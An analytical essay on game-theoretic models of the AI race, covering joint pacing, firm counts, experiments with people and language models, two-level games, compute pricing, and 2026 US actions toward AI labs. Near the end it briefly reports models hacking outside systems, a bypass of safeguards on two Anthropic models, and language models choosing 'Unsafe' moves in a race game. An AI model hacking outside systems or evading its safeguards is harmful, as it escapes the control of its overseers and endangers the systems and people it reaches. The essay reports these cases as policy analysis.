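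Restraint is also harder for states to carry out, because a government can pace only if every leading lab in its country does. States would probably be worse at detecting violations too. American labs might accept the same outside evaluator, but it is hard to imagine China and the United States admitting each other's inspectors to their most secret projects on similar terms. The model also leaves out sabotage and military attack, which states could use against a rival that broke an agreement. So although the condition for preferring joint pacing carries over to states fairly easily, the results on what would sustain it do not.

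Labs also have preferences beyond profit. Semafor reports that Amodei argued in a January 2026 essay that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies, yet carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. A lab chief who believes this cares which country wins as well as which company does, and would find a pause among American labs less attractive if Chinese labs did not join. A model with only two profit-seeking firms would omit this motive.

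### Why more firms mean less safety

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety improves on its own, but in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms must spend resources on it. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Extra teams also generally raised the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

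Past a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Suppose winning is worth 10 to a firm, losing to a rival is worth 0, doom is worth −100, and whoever builds AGI has a 12% chance of causing doom. Building AGI is worth 0.88 × 10 − 0.12 × 100, or −3.2. Letting a rival build it is worth −12, because doom affects everyone, whoever causes it. A firm that expects somebody to build AGI would therefore rather do it itself, although it would prefer that nobody did. Dziuda explains in an article from her public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026), that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

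This could explain why some lab leaders warn of catastrophe while investing billions in the technology. It could also explain why they ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm reduces the pressure to cut safety, so a firm may want it out of self-interest. Fudenberg and Koh mention that critics have a less flattering explanation, which is that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. A firm could have both motives, and a public call for regulation is only weak evidence of which ones it has.

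The same logic can apply to states. Tan's *The Suicide Region* models the United States and China as players in a race to move first, to explain why they are accelerating investment in AI despite acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. Racing at a loss is therefore no evidence that labs are the players, since any player can end up doing so if staying out of the race would not protect it from a disaster and it would rather win than let a rival win.

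The policy results depend more heavily on who the players are:

- **Consolidation.** Fewer firms means less pressure to spend on speed, so mergers can make the race safer. This runs against the usual aim of competition policy. It also works only if firms are the players. If the race is between Washington and Beijing, merging two American labs leaves the number of players at two.
- **Limits on resources.** More resources per firm always bring AGI forward, but their effect on the risk of doom changes sign at the critical market size. As UChicago Harris reports, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can then afford more safety work alongside its development. Limits on computing power are therefore more promising in a crowded field than among two or three large labs.
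- **Commitments.** If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off. A promise that the firm could quietly break would not have this effect.
- **A cautious public project.** A government-sponsored developer that puts safety before speed can offer a safer route to AGI and also encourage private firms to be more careful. It adds a competitor, so it helps only if its caution outweighs the pressure that an extra competitor normally creates.

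A public project would make the government a player alongside the labs but wouldn't give it control over them. The project would also have to stay cautious, because a government that came to see it as a way to beat China would add another fast competitor to the race. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find only that each of these policies can improve welfare in some environments, so a regulator would need to know which environment it was in before choosing one.

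Competition can make firms either rush or delay deployment. In the model of Choi and colleagues, two firms each decide whether to deploy an AI system now or test it first and deploy later. If moving first brings a large advantage, both may deploy too early. Each may also wait for the other to deploy first so that it can learn from the results. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from deploying too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that neither would deploy early even if they coordinated. But in this model, a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty product but much less so for a superintelligence, where letting a rival deploy first would offer no protection.

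### Experiments with people and language models as companies

Two papers from 2026 report experiments that put players into a simplified company race. In the first, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study, and ran sessions between June 2024 and July 2025. They paired participants and told each to act for a company in a technological race. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and always paid more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

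Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

When the maximum was 90%, two players who always chose Safe in a nine-round race would get 59 units each, against an average of about 7 if both always chose Unsafe. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who never did would win the whole prize and expect about 99 units. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group.

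The researchers had predicted more caution at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. People's attitudes to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group behaved less safely in a simple comparison, but the researchers added that group later, and the difference was not significant in a regression that controlled for nationality and other traits.

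The opponent's last move was a better predictor. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players who were ahead tended to choose it more often. All of these patterns came from exploratory analysis, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test in another experiment.

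In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game, with 60 player records for each. Over the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the 56% for people. People varied far more from one another than runs of the same model did.

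Much of this behaviour may not have been strategic. In a separate check, the researchers found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. That model was not one of the seven, so the result is only a reason for caution about them. The models' choices also depended heavily on the prompt. Among those tested this way, describing the company's executive as highly risk-seeking instead of highly risk-averse raised the share of Unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points.

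Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races with three, four or five players. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model shows the steady increase that the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues might suggest. But adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts, so these races don't test that theory.

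In both experiments, only a winner could suffer a setback, and a loser kept the money from earlier rounds. In a race that could end in human extinction, losing would not offer that protection. Players in the experiments could also see each other's moves after every round, so the results don't test the effect of hidden models. And each person played alone for £2, with no board, investors, safety team or government to deal with.

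The instructions described the players as companies, but the payoffs would have been the same if they had been described as countries. The results may help show how players respond to rivals in this kind of race, but they are not evidence that labs are the players.

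## The case for modelling states and labs together

If two governments agree to slow AI development, the slowdown works only if the companies that train the models comply. A slowdown agreed among American companies works only if companies abroad don't take the lead. Companies and countries also both face competitive pressure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a trade-off between speed and safety for each.

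Pressure at one level can add to pressure at the other. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes a cycle it calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which the belief that AI is an arms race leads to both looser rules at home and weak diplomacy abroad. Looser rules let labs go faster, which gives the rival government more reason to worry. A model with only one level can't show this loop. Showing it requires a nested game, which is a game played inside one of the players of a larger game. Roussel and colleagues grant that their two-state model leaves such games out.

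### A safety rule that works until a foreign rival appears

A model with only states can overestimate the benefits of a treaty, as the RAND model does if labs would disobey it. Modelling only labs can lead to the same error about a domestic safety rule, and two papers by the economist Li Gan give a rough idea of the size of that error.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs racing from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses half its computing power to make its AI more capable. The race lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. These figures are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not estimates. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, each would cut its share of computing power for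 this work from 50% to 0.06%. The same progress would then take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 6%.

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds a foreign programme that starts six months behind and never slows down. It would overtake labs that followed the 0.06% rule after about 14 months. Among constant shares that keep the lead, the best by Gan's measure is 2.5%, about 40 times as high, and the worldwide chance of catastrophe is then 57%. Some rules even change from helpful to harmful:

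| Rule for the leading country's labs | Chance of catastrophe, ignoring the rival | Chance of catastrophe, with the rival racing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75% | 80% |
| Do research only with an older model | 68% | 87% |
| Slow down when the monthly risk reaches a ceiling | 65% | 97% |

Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end of the race, when AI is most capable. The rival then catches up just as both countries' systems are most dangerous.

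The reversal depends on assuming that the first country to finish also ends the danger from the other. Without that assumption, an unrestricted race leads to catastrophe 99% of the time, and neither rule makes that worse. The foreign programme also follows a fixed path, so it cannot respond to the leader's restraint by holding back too. The percentages therefore deserve little trust, but they show that a rule can look good or bad depending on whether the model includes a foreign rival.

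### Two-level games

Political scientists have a standard way to model diplomacy and domestic politics together. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes a national leader as playing at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with the people at home who can block a deal. Putnam called the deals that would pass at home a country's win-set. Two countries can reach a deal only if their win-sets overlap.

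Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how strictly to limit the training of new models, on a scale from 0 (no limit) to 10 (a full pause). China's leaders can get any limit from 4 to 8 accepted at home, and the American president can get any limit from 2 to 5, so they can settle on a limit between 4 and 5. If American labs then persuade Congress to block anything above 3, no deal is possible, even if the president would have liked a 6. A model that treats each state as a single player would have based the American payoffs on the president's preferences and predicted an agreement.

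Labs could widen a win-set as well as narrow it. Putnam's main example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. In each government a faction already wanted the policy, and foreign pressure helped it win the argument at home. In talks about AI, such a faction might include lab leaders who would like to slow down but fear their competitors.

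Putnam also distinguished voluntary defection, where a leader chooses to break a promise, from involuntary defection, where the leader cannot keep it because of domestic constraints. Other countries may be unable to tell which has occurred. A narrow win-set, meaning that few deals would be accepted at home, is also useful in bargaining, because a president who can credibly blame Congress may get better terms. Governments therefore have a motive to understate their control over their labs, and a rival that knows this may dismiss a truthful warning that a government's control is limited.

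The framework is most useful for explaining whether a deal gets approved. Congress can block a treaty but has little role once it is approved, whereas a lab that failed to block a treaty could still break it.

### When the lab knows more than its government

Economists use principal–agent models to study cases where instructions aren't followed. A principal, here the state, wants a job done by an agent, here the lab, which knows more about the job and wants something slightly different. The principal must find rewards, penalties and checks that make the agent do roughly what the principal would have done.

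A lab knows better than the government how fast it is developing AI. Suppose secretly breaking a speed limit is worth $20 billion to a lab that cares only about money, and the government has a 25% chance of finding out. A fine would have to exceed $80 billion to deter the lab. If the chance of detection were 80%, the fine would only have to exceed $25 billion. But a company can't pay more than it has, so there may be no fine large enough to deter a lab that expects superintelligence to be worth far more than the company is today. The government would then need to prevent violations instead of punishing them, for instance by controlling access to chips.

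The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for audits but sets no penalties or speed limit. Gan applies the labs-only model to the accord and concludes that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much from going faster. In principal–agent terms, better detection does little without penalties, though a lab that is caught might still fear losing customers or government contracts.

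A lab may also know more than its government about the danger. In the game of building and pausing, a 5% chance of doom produced a prisoner's dilemma and a 20% chance produced a stag hunt. If a lab believes the chance is 20% but tells officials it is 5%, its government will think building is the best reply to anything the rival does. A model with two states takes the probability as given, but in practice much of the evidence for it would come from companies with a stake in the answer.

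This gap in knowledge also limits what a regulator can promise. Some proposals offer both a ceiling on monthly risk and a deadline by which any delay must end. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both only if it can rule out that safety research is very unproductive. Otherwise, the deadline might arrive before the labs have learned enough to stay under the ceiling.

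Compliance is harder for a state with several labs. Suppose each American lab has a 90% chance of obeying a limit, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 73% with three labs and 59% with five. In the RAND model with c at 3, China does better to show restraint only if it thinks the chance of American restraint is above two thirds. An agreement could therefore survive with three American labs and fail with five, even though there are two states in both cases. Mergers between American labs could make a treaty easier to keep.

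### Setting the price of compute and then letting labs race

Sequential models are easier to solve than a full game at both the state and lab levels. In a sequential model, the government first sets a tax, a subsidy or a rule, and the labs then race under it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) is the best worked-out early example.

Their principal wants the race to be safe and can influence the price of compute, the processing power that labs need. Each lab buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. If a lab spends X<sub>p</sub> on performance and X<sub>s</sub> on safety, it gets

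performance p = B × X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>

safety s = A × X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> × p<sup>−θ</sup>

A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance scale with compute. Safety, s, is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so s = 3 means a 75% chance of avoiding one. The important quantity, θ, measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it gets more capable. A high θ means a large "safety tax", the extra cost of building a safe system instead of an equally capable unsafe one. A lab's chance of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets 1 if there is no disaster, every lab loses d if there is one, and all labs pay for their compute.

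When the labs are identical, making compute more expensive makes the race safer if and only if

θ > α/β

If a lab doubles its spending on both performance and safety, the extra safety work multiplies s by 2<sup>α</sup>, and the extra performance multiplies it by 2<sup>−θβ</sup>. With α and β both at 0.5, the two effects cancel at θ = 1. At θ = 0.5, doubling both raises the lab's chance of avoiding a disaster from 75% to 78%, so cheap compute helps. At θ = 2, it lowers the chance to 68%, so a tax on compute would help. A government that taxes compute without knowing θ could make the race more dangerous.

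The results change when the principal can charge different labs different prices. A large enough subsidy to one lab makes disaster as unlikely as the principal wants, because competitors fall so far behind that the favoured lab can spend freely on safety and still win. A smaller subsidy usually reduces the risk if it goes to a lab that is much more worried about safety than its rival, but often increases it if the lab is only somewhat more worried, since the rival may cut corners to keep up. Jensen and colleagues could not solve the model exactly, so they checked that each claim held in equilibria computed for many sets of values, rather than proving it.

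The advice to subsidise one lab heavily also assumes that only one government is giving subsidies. Suppose Washington and Beijing each subsidise a national champion by the same amount. Neither champion pulls ahead, compute is cheaper for both, and the condition for identical labs applies again. If θ is above α/β, two governments that each follow the advice would together make a disaster more likely. Jensen and colleagues note the wider problem that countries may regulate too little in order to outcompete their rivals, but their model has no second government.

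Later sequential models describe the companies in more detail but still mostly leave out the foreign rival. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a regulator announces minimum levels of safety, then the maker of a general-purpose AI invests, and then specialists who adapt it for particular uses invest. In this model, a weak minimum can do more harm than good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) compares policies for a similar supply chain. Audits and fines raise spending on safety without costing the regulator money, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Subsidies raise both safety spending and profits, but they require funding.

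In all of these models, the state is more an influence on the game than a player in it. The regulator in *The Backfiring Effect* has no payoff, because its rules are set outside the model. A government worried about losing to China might never choose the rule that a neutral regulator would.

### Forty-three games of *Intelligence Rising*

Role-playing games can model governments and companies together without solving equations. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise, usually for four teams. Two play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. Every team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, and it can keep either secret. A facilitator then works out what happens. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues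 (2024) summarise 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024.

The games included races between companies, races between states, and proxy races, in which states competed by funding, hiring or otherwise backing companies. Proxy races occurred in most games. Direct competition between states occurred in a large minority of games and usually required nationalisation.

Blocs tended to form along national lines. The Chinese government and the Chinese company often behaved as one player. Their teams spent most turns planning together at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. American companies usually sided with their government too, but often wanted something in return, such as lighter regulation. They also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did. When the American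 government formed a partnership with a company, the company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the most advanced AI, while the state provided military protection.

Cooperation was difficult and usually came from governments, through partnerships with companies or through nationalisation. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, someone often broke the agreement. Facilitators nearly always gave a team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, but no team ever took it.

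These results support modelling both states and labs, since two states alone or two labs alone would not have produced proxy races or secret disobedience. They also suggest that modellers don't need to add other kinds of player. When the designers tried adding other teams in early versions, those with no advanced AI research and no direct authority over it seldom changed the outcome much.

But the evidence is weak. It comes from the recollections of three facilitators, who also designed the game and wrote the paper. Only 17 of the 43 games had completed record forms. Most players were young, well educated and from Europe or North America, so how "China" behaved in the games mostly reflects how Westerners imagine the Chinese government.

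The rules also produced some of the findings. Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act, so it is unsurprising that governments usually lagged. An American team that tried to nationalise a company had to pass extra checks representing opposition from Congress or the courts, which made nationalisation harder for American teams. The blocs are slightly better evidence because no rule required them, but they still show what players expected of the two countries rather than what officials and executives would do.

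### What extra players cost

A game with two players and two actions each has four outcomes, so a modeller needs eight payoffs. With two states and three labs in each, all with two actions, there are 256 outcomes and 2,048 payoffs. That is too many to set by hand, so modellers use formulas with a few parameters, and their conclusions then depend on those formulas. Even with one principal and two labs, Jensen and colleagues had to rely on numerical calculation. Gan studies both domestic rules and an agreement between countries, but acknowledges as a limitation that the work does not solve for labs and governments jointly.

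Extra parameters also make it easier to fit a model to any story. Gan's model of three labs includes a number for how strongly a lab's chance of winning responds to its speed. Nobody has measured that number, so Gan set it at 0.075, which makes labs choose to spend half of their compute on research, as the scenario assumed. A value of 0.061 would have made them choose a quarter, and 0.082 three quarters. The model can therefore show what follows from a race at a given speed, but it isn't evidence that labs race at that speed.

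Modelling states and labs together also makes it harder to explain where the risk comes from. Gan divides the added risk in a race between labs into two causes: the contest to win, and each lab's disregard for the harm it does to the others. The contest accounts for 91% of the added risk if Gan removes it first and 39% if Gan removes it second. Both figures are correct because each cause strengthens the other. Adding governments would add more causes of this kind, and an analyst who wanted to blame labs or states could probably find an order of removal that supported that conclusion.

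A model with only states or only labs is good enough when the missing players would do the same thing under every option it compares. For example, a model of two firms is enough to study the next few months of competition if no government is likely to intervene, and a model of two states is enough to study what governments would do with labs they firmly control.

Depending on the question, a model with only states may be adequate even if states control their labs imperfectly. If c in the RAND model is 10 instead of 3, restraint is the better choice as long as the rival has more than a 20% chance of also showing restraint. A model with only states would then give the right choice even if labs often disobeyed. It would still exaggerate how much the agreement improved safety, because with three labs in each of two countries and a 90% chance that each lab obeys, there is a 47% chance that at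 least one does not.

A model needs both states and labs when a policy aimed at one depends on how the other responds. Examples are a treaty that labs have to obey, a domestic rule that a foreign rival could exploit, and a subsidy that another government might match. The model doesn't have to include every lab and ministry. A single number for the chance that labs comply may be enough, and one number is much easier to vary than 2,048.

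## Who decides in the United States: government power over AI labs in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence about whether American labs would obey their government. The Pentagon tried to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, and the Commerce Department forced the company to switch off its best models. The White House then asked the whole industry to police itself. If labs are instruments of the state, we would expect that they did what the government wanted each time and that the government decided how fast they developed AI.

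A government can have several kinds of power over a lab, and having one doesn't guarantee the others. It may be able to stop the lab from selling a model or running a data centre, or to use the lab's models for its own purposes, such as planning military operations. Steering the lab's research is harder, because the government has to set how quickly the lab makes its models more capable and how much safety work it does. Models of AI races are mostly about steering, such as the choice of pace in the RAND model.

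### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US military began using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (now the Department of War), told his staff to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept that language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. These dates come from a later court opinion, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

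Hegseth could have ended the contract, worth up to $200 million, and bought AI elsewhere. OpenAI and xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic's request for relief from defence department's advance*. Instead, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts, he and President Trump labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security and ordered every federal agency to permanently stop using its products. They also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Officials normally use the supply-chain label against suppliers linked to opponents such as China. On 6 March the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

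Anthropic was able to refuse and keep its limits. It gave the courts evidence that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the legal database Clearinghouse's entry *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That could be many times the value of the Pentagon contract, but it was small compared with the company's prospects. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that by late September, Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. A loss of $2 billion would be 0.1% of that. The company was worth much less in February, and it couldn't have known how far the government would go. Still, the punishment did not stop it from training new models.

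The dispute was over how the military could use Claude, not how fast Anthropic should train its successor. The military also had other suppliers, so one refusal did not leave it without AI. Competition between labs helps a government that wants to use AI, because only one lab has to agree, but it is much less help to a government that wants to slow AI development, which requires all of them to agree.

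The government did not behave like a unitary actor either. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites reports from early June suggesting that the National Security Agency was using Mythos, Anthropic's most capable model, to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The agency belongs to the department that had labelled Anthropic a risk and whose secretary wanted to remove the company as a supplier. The agency may not have broken any order, because the 180 days had not run out.

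### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. DW reported that she said the government could choose not to use Claude but seemed to be punishing the company for criticising it in public. In August she ruled for Anthropic and called the label "unlawful retaliation", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). She also described the evidence the government had submitted to justify its actions as "slim".

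A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under the other law, a 2018 act on the security of government purchasing. In April the judges refused to suspend the label while the case continued. They thought Anthropic was likely to suffer some irreparable harm, but they gave more weight to the danger of interfering with how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. On 25 September they upheld the label by two votes to one.

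Some of the court's reasoning could apply to any lab. At the May hearing, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, worried that Claude might not work as the government wanted because AI models are unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every leading model is unpredictable in this sense. CCIA, a technology trade association, complained in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk.

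On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Unless that court reverses the decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Lin ruled against the broader attempt to cut the company off, but a government appeal was likely, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

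The label can also hurt Anthropic beyond its legal scope. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. If many dropped them, Hegseth would get much of the boycott he tried to order. A lab deciding whether to refuse the government therefore has to consider how cautious its customers are, as well as what a court would allow.

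### Ten days in June

Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony for a similar one (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*). The order creates a voluntary 30-day process in which labs can give the government access to their most advanced models for classified testing before release. It rejects any requirement for a licence or advance approval.

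A lab can therefore formally refuse, but The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe officials expect early access and continuous consultation around major launches. After what had happened to Anthropic in March, other labs had some reason not to test that belief. The government's framework for these reviews is confidential, so outsiders have difficulty judging how voluntary the reviews are. In September, advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

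Ten days after Trump rejected licensing in general, the Commerce Department required a licence from one company, Anthropic. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes the events. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About a day later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any "foreign person" in the world, including foreign members of its own staff. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

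Anthropic objected that Lutnick had given no specifics about the security concern and argued that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions, but it complied. Knowingly violating export controls is a crime, so refusing could have had much worse consequences than losing a contract. This was the year's clearest case of the government overruling a lab, and it supports the argument that a government prevails when it cares enough about the outcome.

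The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Lutnick relied on export-control law, but when a foreigner uses a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country, as noted in a *Harvard Law Review* analysis. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Fable 5 was available again a week later, whereas Lin's final ruling in the Pentagon dispute came about six months after the government's first measures. A government can therefore hold back a model for a few weeks even on weak legal grounds, because the shutdown may end before a court issues a final ruling, but a permanent system of control would have to survive legal challenges.

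The order restricted who could use two finished models but did not forbid Anthropic from training another. American staff could presumably continue training models, although losing the help of foreign colleagues might have slowed them down. Switching off a public model also does little to reduce the risk that a lab loses control of a system it uses only internally.

Lutnick made the decision, but he acted on a warning from a company that hosts Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic. Rasser argues that the government had no trusted way to check such a warning, so one company's unverified claims could determine whether the public had access to another's product. A government in that position can stop a lab, but it relies partly on other companies to know when it should.

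### Equity stakes and a "morally binding" accord

Some officials were also considering a financial share in the labs. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own 50% of large AI companies. The administration had already taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel.

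A small stake would give the government little influence over research, while half of a company's voting shares could give it a great deal. Either stake would also change the government's financial incentives. Suppose a delay for safety reasons costs a lab $10 billion in profit. With no stake, the government loses about $2 billion in tax, at the federal rate of 21%. If it also owns half of the company, its total loss is about $6 billion. Owning shares in the labs would therefore give the government more power to slow them down, but it would also increase the government's financial losses from doing so.

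On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed it, agreeing to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The vice president said the administration preferred to work with AI companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. Amodei called the accord "a start", and Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

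The labs had recently given the public reason to worry about self-regulation. According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

The accord originally had no deadlines. After a meeting with the government's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to several, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

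- **By 31 December 2026**, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board meet by then to review compliance.

The controls are meant to keep models from accessing digital systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

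Two months of White House pressure turned general promises into promises with deadlines. This is a mild form of steering, since none of the deadlines limits how fast a lab may develop AI. A signatory could miss a deadline without breaking a law, though it might expect trouble with the government. Anthropic has particular reason to be careful, because one of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex".

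Binding rules could follow. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and the task force has commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". According to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*, the task force had 120 days in mid-October to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development. That period ends in February 2027.

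### Soft nationalisation

Soft nationalisation is growing government control over labs that remain privately owned. The Cairo Review describes it as a sequence of three stages, each of which has some counterpart in American events:

| Stage | What the government gains | Closest American example in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visibility | Model tests, incident reports and information about large computing clusters | Voluntary access to models before release |
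| Conditional permission | A say over certain training runs, releases and users | The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Operational integration | Classified development, priority use of computing power and close ties to defence work | The reported use of Mythos by the National Security Agency |

The stages make more sense as a list of powers than as a timetable. The military was already using Claude in 2024, well before the Commerce Department tried to control who could access Anthropic's models. The government's visibility into AI labs has also declined in one respect. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to share safety-test results and information about large computing clusters, but Trump revoked it in January 2025, and the access he established in 2026 is voluntary.

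Operational integration also doesn't guarantee government control over research. A lab might run its models in secret military facilities and still decide for itself when to train the next one. Conditional permission matters more to a model of an AI race if it covers training, because the government could then refuse or delay the next AI system. In 2026 the government used that kind of power only over access to finished systems.

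In this account, the government would seriously consider full nationalisation, or taking over a lab, only after softer measures had failed or a crisis had occurred. A model that crosses a widely recognised danger threshold could push Washington towards a takeover, especially if the lab itself says general release would be unsafe. A major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI models, or a Chinese breakthrough could have the same effect.

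The government is more likely to depend on a single lab if that lab gets far ahead. In March the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI and xAI, but it would find a refusal much harder to tolerate from the only company with a decisive military system. The government might then take command at the point where the race matters most, as those who favor modeling states as the players expect. It would have less need to do so if several labs remained close together.

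### Whether to go further

The strongest argument for more government control comes from the labs' own statements. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations because it thought the model could be dangerous in the wrong hands. It thereby accepted, as The Cairo Review argues, that some AI models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. It is then hard to justify leaving that decision to a private company alone. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. Government control could also make an international agreement easier to keep, because a government that ran the labs would not have to persuade them to comply.

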